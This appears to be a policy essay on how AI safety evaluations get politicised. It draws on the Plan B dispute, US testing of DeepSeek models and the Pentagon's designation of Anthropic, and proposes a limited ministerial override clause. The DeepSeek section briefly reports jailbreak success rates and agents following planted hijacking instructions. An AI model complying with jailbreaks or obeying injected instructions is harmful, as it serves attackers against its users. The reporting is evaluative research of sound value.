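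An evaluator can fail this test without altering any data. In the imaginary bioweapons trial, the model's effect was significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level, and an honest evaluator could use either. But an evaluator that used 95% for a domestic developer and 90% for a foreign one would clear the domestic model and fail the foreign one on identical results. Each verdict would look reasonable on its own, and only someone who compared the two would see the inconsistency.

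An unpopular verdict is not politicised if the evaluator would have failed any company's model with the same results. An honest error is not politicised either. Testers who accidentally examine an outdated version of a model would have made the same mistake with a competitor's. A politicised verdict can also be correct. If a minister tells an evaluator to fail a political enemy's model, and the model happens to be dangerous, the public is safer but has no reason to trust the evaluator's next verdict.

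A minister can make an openly political decision without changing the safety verdict, for example by accepting that a model is dangerous and releasing it anyway because an ally needs it.

Deciding which facts count as evidence is the hard part. If a country's law obliges developers to give user data to its intelligence services, a security evaluator should consider that, so a fair swap would change the developer's country but keep the legal duty. People who want a particular verdict can often get it by reclassifying a convenient fact as evidence or as irrelevant.

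An evaluator could run the test as an experiment by giving graders the same results under different company names. Suppose 20 graders are told the model comes from company A and six fail it, while 20 others are told it comes from company B and 12 fail it. The failure rates differ by 30 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 59 points, so even a gap this large would only just count as evidence of bias. Few evaluators have 40 people qualified to grade a bioweapons trial, and some of them might recognise the model anyway.

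### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can rarely run such an experiment, but they can look for signs that usually accompany a politicised verdict.

One possible sign of a politicised verdict is that officials wrote the reasons after they had settled the outcome, which dates on memos and emails sometimes reveal. But a sound verdict can show the same sign, because people often reach a good judgement before they can explain it well, and lawyers often ask for a fuller explanation later. A politicised verdict can also lack it, because a careful official who wants to hide a political motive will write the reasons first.

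A departure from precedent is a more informative sign of politicisation, because earlier cases show how the body treats similar products when there is no controversy. If it has treated 50 similar products one way and treats a controversial one differently, the controversy may be the cause. The body may also have learned something new, or the old practice may have been wrong. AI evaluators have so few precedents, and change their tests so often, that this sign will be hard to use for some years.

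Officials may skip a required step, such as consulting an expert, because they fear what the expert would tell them or because they are short of time or staff. A body that has already made up its mind can still complete every step.

One sign of a politicised verdict is that the government publishes findings that support its policy and withholds the rest. Security can justify withholding some findings, such as the details of a successful cyberattack. Even a government that publishes every result can politicise a verdict by choosing which tests the evaluator runs.

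Suppose one verdict in ten is politicised, and a particular sign appears in 60% of politicised verdicts and 20% of honest ones. A verdict with that sign then has a 25% chance of being politicised. With two such signs the chance is 50%, and with three it is 75%. This assumes that the signs are independent, which they often aren't. In a real emergency, honest officials may skip a consultation, depart from precedent and write up their reasons afterwards, all because they are in a hurry. The second and third signs then add very little evidence to the first.

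### Emergency contraception in the United States

The American dispute over Plan B, an emergency contraceptive pill, lasted ten years and is unusually well documented. In April 2003 the pill's maker asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to allow sales without a prescription. The agency's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favour, and its review staff agreed. In May 2004 the acting director of the FDA's drug centre refused, citing a lack of data on girls under 16.

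Members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), their audit agency, to investigate. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2005) compared the Plan B refusal with the FDA's 67 other decisions on such requests between 1994 and 2004. Advisers had considered 23 of the 68 applications, and Plan B was the only one the agency refused after they had recommended approval. The directors of the two offices that reviewed the drug would normally have signed the refusal letter, but they and the director above them disagreed with the decision, so the centre's acting director signed it himself. The centre's head had signed none of the other 93 letters on these applications.

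The auditors also heard conflicting accounts of when the FDA made its decision. Four senior reviewers recalled their superiors telling them, months before the staff finished their reviews in April 2004, that the agency would refuse the application. The minutes of a January meeting record the acting director's concern about "very limited data" on younger girls. On 2 May, four days before the refusal, he asked a colleague for help with wording about how young adolescents think, which on its own would look like a search for reasons after the event. He told the auditors that he had been 90% sure of the outcome by January, had made his final decision only in the last few weeks, and had not acted on anyone's orders.

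His concern had some basis. Only 29 of the 585 people in the maker's study of how women used the pill were aged 14 to 16, and none were younger. In this age group, 82% took the second pill at the right time, compared with 78% of older participants, but the group was so small that the true figure could be anywhere from about 68% to 96%. The head of the FDA's office for children's medicines shared his doubts about applying results from older adolescents to younger ones.

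But the FDA had not held other drugs to this standard. Its reviewers told GAO that it had long applied results from older people to younger adolescents, and it had set no age limit on any other contraceptive. The acting director acknowledged that his reasoning was unprecedented for a drug of this kind, but said the agency had recently begun to pay more attention to children. Judging by the other 67 cases, the FDA would probably have approved an equally safe drug with equally thin data on young teenagers if the drug had been unrelated to sex.

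The audit could not show who was responsible, because it did not examine contacts between the FDA and the rest of the executive branch. But in 2009 a federal judge in New York, Edward Korman, found that the agency had acted under political pressure and ordered it to let 17-year-olds buy the pill without a prescription.

In 2011, under a Democratic administration, the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, was ready to remove the age limit from a one-pill version, Plan B One-Step, and said publicly that the agency's experts had found it safe for all females who could become pregnant. On 7 December the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered her to refuse. Sebelius said publicly that about 10% of girls can bear children by the age of 11.1, that the youngest girls think and behave differently from older adolescents, and that the maker's studies had not covered every age at which girls could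 buy the pill. President Barack Obama supported her and said he had not taken part in the decision.

In *Tummino v. Hamburg* (2013), Korman called the secretary's action "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". He reasoned that very few 11-year-olds would use the pill, and that the FDA let shops sell drugs more dangerous to children with only a warning on the label. He ordered the agency to make this type of emergency contraceptive available without a prescription or an age limit. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in June 2013, and the FDA approved Plan B One-Step for all ages.

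Checking whether the other party would have decided differently would not have identified either refusal as politicised, because a Republican and a Democratic administration reached the same result for similar reasons. Both had to worry about voters who disliked the idea of young girls buying contraceptives, and Sebelius acted 11 months before a presidential election. The right test here is whether the same administration would have refused a different product with similar evidence.

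Sebelius's order was better than the 2004 refusal in one respect, because it carried her name and left the FDA's scientific conclusion in public view. But she presented it as a judgement about missing data. If she had accepted that the pill was safe and argued that parents should be involved, voters could have judged that argument directly. She had little legal room to do so, because open sale of a drug depended on whether people could use it safely and effectively without a doctor. A politician with a moral or electoral objection therefore had good reason to express it as a scientific one.

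### DeepSeek and the American testers

The clearest example from AI evaluation is the American centre's testing of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on nearly all of them, and solved over 20% more of the tasks in software engineering and cyber operations. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less to use on average.

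DeepSeek's models did worse on security. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. The testers also planted instructions meant to divert AI agents from their users' tasks. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as the American ones. (The ratio alone doesn't show how often this happened, and 12 times 1% is a much smaller danger than 12 times 5%.) DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

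Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests could not support the second claim, because they covered three models from one Chinese company. It is hard to imagine Lutnick drawing the same conclusion about all foreign AI if a French developer's models had done as badly, or about all American AI if a Californian developer's had.

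A politician's exaggeration doesn't make the measurements wrong, but critics attacked the measurements too. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, argued in October 2025 that the evaluation was a political attack. He pointed out that it had found no spyware or hidden access in the models, and said it presented the ordinary weaknesses of openly published models as a foreign threat.

Earlier research gives some support to each side. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests on DeepSeek's R1 model, and their attack worked every time. They had no part in the administration's campaign against Chinese AI, so the centre's finding about jailbreaks is probably sound. But the same attack worked 96% of the time on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from the American company Meta, so this kind of weakness is not unique to Chinese models. The centre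 did include one open American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, in its comparison, which partly answers Hartford's complaint.

The propaganda result is the easiest to fault. A test for Communist Party narratives will naturally find more of them in Chinese models, and the centre published no equivalent test for American official narratives. If the two countries were swapped, nobody would have run the test. The finding may still be accurate, and useful to a company choosing a chatbot, but the comparison can't show which country's models are more politically distorted.

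The centre's next major report on DeepSeek was more careful. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026, had no triumphant quotation from a minister attached. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. These are some of the scores, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
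| Cyber challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Moving software between languages (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96 | 95 | 96 |

The testers combined such scores using a method borrowed from school examinations, in which a model's chance of solving a task depends on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty. Every additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

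The size of the gap depends heavily on the tests used. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, and in mathematics it was almost level with the best. The American centre had committed to its tests beforehand, so it could not have tried to embarrass DeepSeek by picking the cyber and software tests after seeing the scores. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it had set the model up properly.

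These precautions do not rule out every kind of bias. Someone who already knows which tasks Chinese models do poorly on can choose an unfavourable set before seeing any scores. The centre built PortBench itself and keeps the questions private, as Scale does with DualChem, so outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair.

When evaluators publish a result that embarrasses the government, it is good evidence of their honesty. NIST reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The cost comparison in 2025 had favoured the American models. Testers who adjusted their findings to suit Lutnick would be unlikely to have published the change.

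The 2026 report had no results on jailbreaks, hijacked agents or propaganda, the tests on which DeepSeek had done worst. Their omission could be a sign of selective publication, but an anti-Chinese bias would have favoured including them. On the published evidence, politics shaped the choice of subject and the way Lutnick presented the first report, but most of the measurements would probably have been the same if another country had run the tests.

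### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, although no evaluator had failed the company's models. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth reached the security verdict himself, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether he acted lawfully.

The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In late 2025, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services, which would have meant treating it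 as essential to national security.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

Anthropic sued in California under one of the two laws that the Pentagon had relied on, and won. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated 27 August, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. Nearly every sign of a politicised verdict appears in her account:

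- **Late reasons.** The four-page memo that explained the risk was dated 2 March, one working day after Hegseth had announced the outcome.
- **Departure from precedent.** Congress had written the law to deal with sabotage by an adversary, and the Pentagon had recorded no such concern about Anthropic before that week.
- **Skipped procedure.** The rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. It came instead from Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating the contract. Nothing in the record discussed less drastic measures, as the law required.
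- **Selective disclosure.** Anthropic saw the documents behind the decision only after it had sued.

Some of these have innocent explanations. Michael said that his office had taken over such assessments for AI in a reorganisation. A government that feared sabotage might also have had to act before it could write a proper memo. But Hegseth wanted the Pentagon to keep using Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with urgent fear of it. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about a new contract that "we are very close here".

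The official reasons also changed. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. A week later he dropped this claim, and nobody answered Anthropic's evidence that it couldn't reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. It conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

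That concession makes the swap test unusually easy to apply. Any other developer could also tamper with its next model, but the Pentagon designated only Anthropic. Anthropic differed from the others in its refusal of the contract terms and its public criticism. American law on retaliation requires a further swap, between a company that refuses publicly and one that refuses quietly. The government had to prove that it *would* have designated the quiet company too, not just that it *could* have. It argued that the risk would have been identical. Lin was not persuaded, partly because nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

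Defenders of the designation object that the refusal itself was evidence. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief for the government in the appeal case. The day after Lin's ruling, he argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. A general can reasonably worry about a supplier that disapproves of the mission. That worry is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor to use Claude in work unrelated to the military. The government eventually conceded that it had no legal basis for that ban.

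Anthropic had challenged the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, before the appeals court in Washington. The judges had sounded more sympathetic to the government from the start. They wrote in an April order that Anthropic's refusal, not its speech, had prompted the decision; the order is reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). After Lin's ruling, government lawyers told the judges that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

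On 25 September the court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen Henderson dissented (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude was a security risk (quoted in Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). It held that Hegseth had stayed within the Act and the Constitution because weighing the risks of new technology was his responsibility, according to Clearinghouse's case summary in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

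The difference in statutes explains only part of the disagreement. Anthropic complained of retaliation in both courts, but only one accepted the claim. The appeals majority deferred more to the executive on security. Such deference may be right for judges, who know little about warfare, but it allows a court to uphold a verdict without establishing that politics had no influence on it. A minister may have adequate grounds for a verdict and still have reached it for other reasons.

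The ruling may not be final. On 13 October Anthropic petitioned all the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The petition was still undecided on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

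Of the three cases, this one has the strongest evidence of a politicised verdict. A test result, or even a specific intelligence report, that singled Anthropic out would weaken that evidence, but the record Lin reviewed contained neither.

### Two harder cases

In all three disputes, officials presented their conclusions as judgements about safety, security or performance. Suppose instead that an ally's power grid is under attack in wartime and the imaginary bioweapons model could help to restore it. The model has failed its evaluation because it would add 0.012 expected attacks a year, above the limit of 0.01. The minister reads that figure out in Parliament, accepts that it is correct, and allows the release because the ally's need is greater.

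This verdict is not politicised, because the evaluator would have reached it under any minister and it still stands. The swap test also applies to the minister's decision. If the minister would have refused the same request from a company that funds the opposition, the decision was partisan. Voters would be well placed to suspect this, because they would know the risk and could compare the case with the next one. They would lose that advantage if the minister instead asked the evaluator to report 0.009 to keep up morale.

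Now suppose that the minister has done nothing, but the evaluator is sure that failing the model would lead to an override and a full release. The evaluator therefore assumes that three groups a year will attempt an attack, although it believes the number is four. This lowers its estimate to 0.009 additional attacks a year, so the model passes. In return, the developer quietly agrees to supply the model only to vetted hospitals, which reduces the real addition to 0.004 attacks a year.

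This verdict is politicised because the evaluator would have reported 0.012 under a minister with no interest in the model. It is politicised even though no politician has interfered and the public is safer than it would have been after an override. Outsiders would find none of the usual signs of politicisation, because the evaluator wrote its reasons before the verdict, followed its normal procedure and published its report.

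The evaluator could have been honest and still tried to limit the harm. It could have failed the model, reported that a full release would add 0.012 attacks a year, and noted that a release to vetted hospitals would add only 0.004. If the minister were equally likely to choose either release, the expected addition would be 0.008 attacks a year. Honesty would then lead to 0.004 more expected attacks a year than dishonesty, or one more every 250 years.

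Some evaluators would think an accurate report was not worth that. But if an evaluator understated the danger, health services would prepare for a smaller one than it believed existed, and other developers would expect the same leniency. If the minister found out, nobody outside the evaluator could tell which of its other figures it had adjusted.

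## What a limited override clause would have to say

An evaluator is most tempted to understate a danger when it expects a minister to respond to an honest verdict by overriding it and fully releasing the AI system. A law could reduce that temptation by limiting what a minister may release, to whom and for how long. The minister would keep a reserve power for emergencies, and the evaluator would know the limits of any release that could follow an accurate report.

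If a country already requires frontier models to pass an evaluation before release, a legislature writing a limited override clause has to decide which step a minister may overrule, who must sign, on what grounds, and whether ministers may relax verdicts, tighten them or both. It also has to decide what the public sees, how to handle secret evidence, how long an override lasts and who can challenge it.

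### The power itself

Ministers should be able to suspend the consequence of a verdict but not change the verdict itself. A model that failed would stay on the record as a failure, so hospitals and the developer's engineers could still prepare for the danger. A minister who thinks the test was faulty should have to demand a new one and publish the reasons. If the law uses a vague standard such as "unacceptable", a minister may honestly disagree with the evaluator about what it means, and can explain the disagreement in the suspension order while leaving the verdict in place.

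A single minister can act within an hour, but a lobby then has to persuade only one person. A whole cabinet is harder to lobby, but no single member answers for its decisions. A legislature acts most openly, but it may take weeks and can't easily examine secret evidence. A reasonable compromise is for two named ministers to sign the override and the legislature to vote on it afterwards. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes an old Swedish rule that made the king's decisions void unless a minister also signed and answered for them. A prime minister can dismiss a colleague who refuses to sign, but people would notice the dismissal.

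The grounds for an override need to be narrow. "National security" alone would cover almost anything, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. Two grounds seem necessary: an urgent threat that only the failed model can help counter, and intelligence that the evaluator has not seen. The clause should exclude jobs, investment and national prestige, because they are reasons to change the standard for every developer.

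Even with a precise list, someone has to judge whether the facts fit it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that rules in general move discretion to defining the trigger and verifying that it has been met. A court can ask for evidence if the clause applies only when a threat exists, but it has little to examine if the clause applies when "the minister is satisfied" that one exists.

If a minister can relax or tighten verdicts, lobbies for leniency and for strictness both benefit. It makes sense to put more conditions on relaxing, because a mistaken release may be permanent, while a mistaken hold on a model ends when the order lapses. Tightening needs limits too, because a month's delay could ruin a small developer. The law could make the government compensate a developer if a court quashes the hold, though a minister might then hesitate to act on a real danger.

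### Publicity, secrets and time limits

Ministers should publish an override on the day they sign it, along with their names, their reasons and the evaluator's reply. A year-end report would come too late for anyone to object while the override was in force.

Some of a minister's reasons for an override will be secret. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that governments should be able to classify the content of a record but never its existence, and that anyone who withholds something should state why and for how long. British law already requires roughly this when a minister gives the nuclear regulator a secret direction. Someone outside the government should still see the evidence, and the best candidates are evaluators with security clearances and a small cross-party committee of legislators.

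A court can also examine secret evidence. British courts hear some national security cases partly behind closed doors. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, argues for the party that has to leave the room, but generally can't discuss the secret material with that party. A developer might therefore lose without learning exactly why, which is unfair, but less unfair than having no hearing.

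The Treasury's orders to the Bank of England last three months, which is too long for an order about an AI model that may be out of date by then. Thirty days is enough for most emergencies. Only the legislature should be able to extend an order, because a minister who could renew it every month could keep it in force indefinitely.

The law has to give someone other than the developer, such as the evaluator, an explicit right to challenge an override in court. A developer will sue over an order that blocks its model's release, but it has no reason to challenge one that allows the release. The people at risk may be the entire public, and courts often refuse to hear someone with no special stake in a case.

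### A sample clause

In plain words, such a clause might read:

1. The evaluator's findings and verdicts are its own. No minister may change them or ask the evaluator to change them. A minister who believes a test was faulty may publish the reasons and, once for each verdict, require a new test within 14 days.
2. The prime minister and a minister who is not responsible for promoting the AI industry may together sign an order about one named model.
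3. A *release order* may let named users reach a failed model on the developer's computers, if there is an urgent threat to life or essential services that no approved model can meet. It may not let anyone publish or transfer the weights.
4. A *holding order* may delay a model that has passed, if there is intelligence of a serious danger that the evaluator had not considered.
5. On the day they sign, the ministers must publish the order, their reasons, the verdict, the evaluator's reply and the developer's donations to their party in the past five years. They may withhold secret details, but must show them to cleared evaluators and a cross-party committee.
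6. An order ends after 30 days unless the legislature extends it. While the legislature is dissolved, the leader of the largest opposition party must also sign any release order.
7. The developer, the evaluator or the committee may challenge an order in court. The court must rule within ten days.
8. A developer must wait 14 days after a pass before it publishes a model's weights.
9. The evaluator must publish a log of every contact with ministers or their staff about a named model.

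### A false alarm from an outdated test

An evaluator asks novices 100 questions about making nerve agents. A model fails if it raises their average score by more than ten points over what they would score with the internet alone. Novices with a new model score 71. The evaluator fails the model for adding 21 points, because novices with only the internet scored 50 in its test two years ago. But search engines have improved since then, and novices without the model would now score 68, so the model adds only three points.

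The developer complains to a minister, who can't sign a release order because there is no emergency. The minister can require a new test and publish the developer's argument. The evaluator measures the internet-only score again, finds that the model adds only three points, and passes the model. The mistake delays the model by about two weeks without requiring any politician to judge the chemistry.

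The clause would let the minister ask for a new test only once, because a dangerous model could pass by luck. If such a model has a 10% chance of passing any one test, it has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five. An evaluator might repeat its mistake in the second test, so developers would also need an ordinary right to appeal to a tribunal with technical members.

### A donor's model before an election

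Suppose a company has given the governing party £5 million, and its model has failed its evaluation. A month before a general election, the company offers to announce a data centre with 2,000 jobs if the government lets it launch the model.

Jobs are not one of the grounds, so the ministers would have to pretend there was an emergency. They would also have to disclose the £5 million on the same day, limit the release to named users and show any secret evidence to the committee. A release to a few power companies would be worth far less to the developer than the public launch it wanted.

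The British Parliament dissolves 25 working days before a general election, so an order signed a month before the vote could last until about polling day with no Parliament to debate it and no committee of MPs to see the evidence. The sample clause therefore requires the opposition leader's signature, though that protection would be weak if the company had also given money to the opposition. A standing committee of judges or former ministers could examine the evidence while Parliament is dissolved.

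Ministers could also take the easier option of telephoning the evaluator before it reached its verdict and mentioning how much the data centre mattered. The clause would do nothing about this unless somebody recorded the call in the log.

### A pass that worries the intelligence services

A different model raises novices' success rate at the imaginary bioweapons task from 10% to 15%. If four groups a year attempt an attack, and one in 50 of those that master the task carries it out, the model adds 4 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.004 attacks a year. This is below the limit of 0.01, so the model passes.

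A spy then reports that there are 12 such groups. If so, the model adds 0.012 attacks a year and should have failed. The ministers sign a holding order and show the report to the evaluator's cleared staff, who can repeat the calculation in an afternoon. If the staff believe the spy, they change their own verdict, and the order has only gained time.

If they think there is an even chance that the spy is right, their estimate is halfway between the two figures, at 0.008, and the model still passes. The ministers may trust the spy more, and they can keep the hold for the rest of the 30 days. After that they would have to persuade the legislature, most of whose members can't see the report.

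A government could also exaggerate intelligence to punish a company that had criticised it. The evaluator's reply would help to reveal this, because ministers would have to publish it even if it were one sentence stating that the secret evidence had not changed the estimate.

### When the weights are already public

The holding order works only if the developer still controls the model. If the company published the weights on the day of the pass and the spy reported a week later, ministers could stop further downloads from the company's own site but could not recover copies already downloaded. Rosenbacke and colleagues also list the inability to recall weights as one point where comparisons with older safeguards, such as product recalls, fail.

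The 14-day wait in the sample clause is meant to address this problem, but it helps only with warnings that arrive within those 14 days. A longer wait would allow time for more warnings, but it would also delay every harmless open model. A wait of any length does nothing about a thief who copies the weights or a foreign developer that never submitted its model.

At the end of 2026 the gap is much wider in Britain and the United States, because neither country requires a developer to wait for an evaluator. A company can publish a model's weights while AISI is still testing it.

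Once dangerous weights are public, the evaluator's findings are more useful than any order, because hospitals and software companies can learn from them what to prepare for. A minister who then suppressed the findings to avoid embarrassment would do more harm than one who had openly allowed the release.

### A map of who can overrule whom

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a first step that needs no new law. An AI company would publish a "governance map" showing who has the power to stop a training run above a stated size, the release of a model above a stated level of ability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. The map would also show who can override these powers and which body must be told of an override. An independent supervisor inside the company would eventually hold the powers, first by contract and later by law, and would also record decisions not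 to act.

The paper asks companies for a map, not governments, but the same idea works for public evaluators. A short version, with the sample clause added for comparison, might look like this:

| Power | Who holds it | Who can overrule them | Duty to report an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designating a model as "covered" (US) | Director of the NSA | Secretary of War, president | None in the executive order |
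| Publishing evaluations (US) | Acting head of CAISSI | Commerce Secretary, president | None known |
| Publishing evaluations (UK) | AISI's directors | Cabinet Office ministers | None known |
| Keeping a failed model off the market (sample clause) | Evaluator | Two ministers, for 30 days | To the public, on the same day |

The last column is the informative one. Governments could fill its gaps by promising to publish every override, without giving anyone a new power.

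A map lists only formal powers, so it would have left out the National Cyber Director's reported part in halting the American centre's reports. Rosenbacke and colleagues also concede that a map shows outsiders where to apply pressure. Three of the four work on tools for reviewing such decisions, and they disclose this interest.

### Outside assessors for the American tests

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon designate outside assessors for the classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409. It names MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and federally funded centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, under which outside assessors check cloud computing services and federal agencies then decide whether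 to authorise the services.

NIST would consult the NSA and CISA on the published criteria for "trusted partners", which would depend on the functions the partners perform. The federation accepts that adding another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff.

These assessors would be independent of developers but not of the Pentagon, which sponsors them and has been in open conflict with Anthropic. Their reports would still give the NSA's director something definite to disagree with. To limit overrides, the government would also have to publish how often the director rejected an assessment, which it could do without revealing anything about the tests.

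### Bills to give the American centre a basis in law

The bill furthest along is the U.S. *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June, according to Roll Call. Under the 16 June text, the Commerce Secretary appoints the centre's director through an under secretary. The bill gives the director no fixed term or protection from dismissal, and neither allows nor forbids political instructions about a particular model.

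The bill leaves publication to the director, who "may" release an evaluation if he or she thinks it appropriate but could still lose the job over that decision. Information from a developer would stay confidential unless the developer agreed to its release. The bill doesn't make clear whether this covers test results for a model the developer supplied. If it does, developers could block the publication of bad results for their own models.

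The bill also bars every level of government from using that information to regulate the developer's related activities. It gives the director no power to make or enforce rules, so there would be no binding verdict to override. The section would expire after five years, and the centre would then depend on another Congress and president to renew it.

The 2 June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which would create the licensed auditors, also lets the Commerce Secretary appoint the centre's director and has no rule on dismissal or political direction. It goes further by requiring the centre to publish periodic summaries of the auditors' findings, though the director could remove whatever he or she thought necessary to protect trade secrets, national security or public safety. The centre could charge fees to auditors and large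 developers and spend them without asking Congress each year, which would make it harder to cut off its funding. The section on the centre would expire after only three years.

The draft's standard of safety would cause more trouble, because auditors would have to judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. That means weighing a possible cure for a disease against a possible attack, and elected politicians have the best claim to make that part of the judgement. If a minister disagreed with an auditor's answer, the dispute would not be over a technical mistake, and pressure to override the auditor would be hard to resist.

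Neither text was close to becoming law in the autumn. In mid-September, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that Congress was still debating AI regulation and was unlikely to vote soon. In October the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds asked the White House to give the centre enough money and expertise. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they also wanted qualified third parties to test models alongside the government.

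### Trump v. Slaughter

The Constitution might not allow Congress to protect the head of an evaluator from dismissal. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held on 29 June 2026 that the president may dismiss at will members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress had allowed the president to remove FTC members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct, but in 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

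The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected the commission's members. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the president. He also argued that when officials use power badly, voters should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the ruling gave the president far greater power than ever before, according to FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*.

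An American evaluator that could block a model would almost certainly fall under this ruling. The Court held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties", and keeping a company's product off the market is a clear example. Congress could create such an evaluator, but probably could not stop the president from dismissing its head for failing a model from a company the president favours.

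The law is less clear for a body that only tests and reports. The Court did not define the limits of executive power, and noted that it had previously treated powers "of an investigative and informative nature" differently when they were used to assist Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audited the FDA's decision on Plan B, is part of the legislative branch, and its head serves a 15-year term. Congress could probably set up an AI evaluator there and protect its head from the president. But that evaluator could not itself restrict a model, so it seems that under American law an evaluator cannot have both that power and protection from the president.

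The present centre has neither advantage. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the power to appoint an official normally includes the power to remove them, unless a statute provides otherwise. The Commerce Secretary could therefore dismiss the director under either House text. The *Slaughter* ruling left open whether Congress may still protect lower-ranking officers like the director, and whether the president may dismiss them directly.

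Central banks are a weaker precedent in America than elsewhere for the same reason. The Court suggested that the Federal Reserve might be an exception because it resembles the national banks of the early republic, and no AI evaluator has that history. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, it let the Fed governor Lisa Cook stay in office while her case continued. The Congressional Research Service reads that ruling as upholding the governors' protection from removal. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let her argue her case.

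Congress could still set general procedural rules for agencies, which the Congressional Research Service points out the Court has never questioned. It could require a minimum number of members, or more than a bare majority, before a commission acts. But these rules can leave a commission unable to act. Trump's dismissals left the FTC with two members, both Republicans, so a minimum of three would have stopped it from acting until the Senate confirmed another. An AI commission with too few members to act would block every model if each release needed its approval, and would let every model through if releases could go ahead unless it objected.

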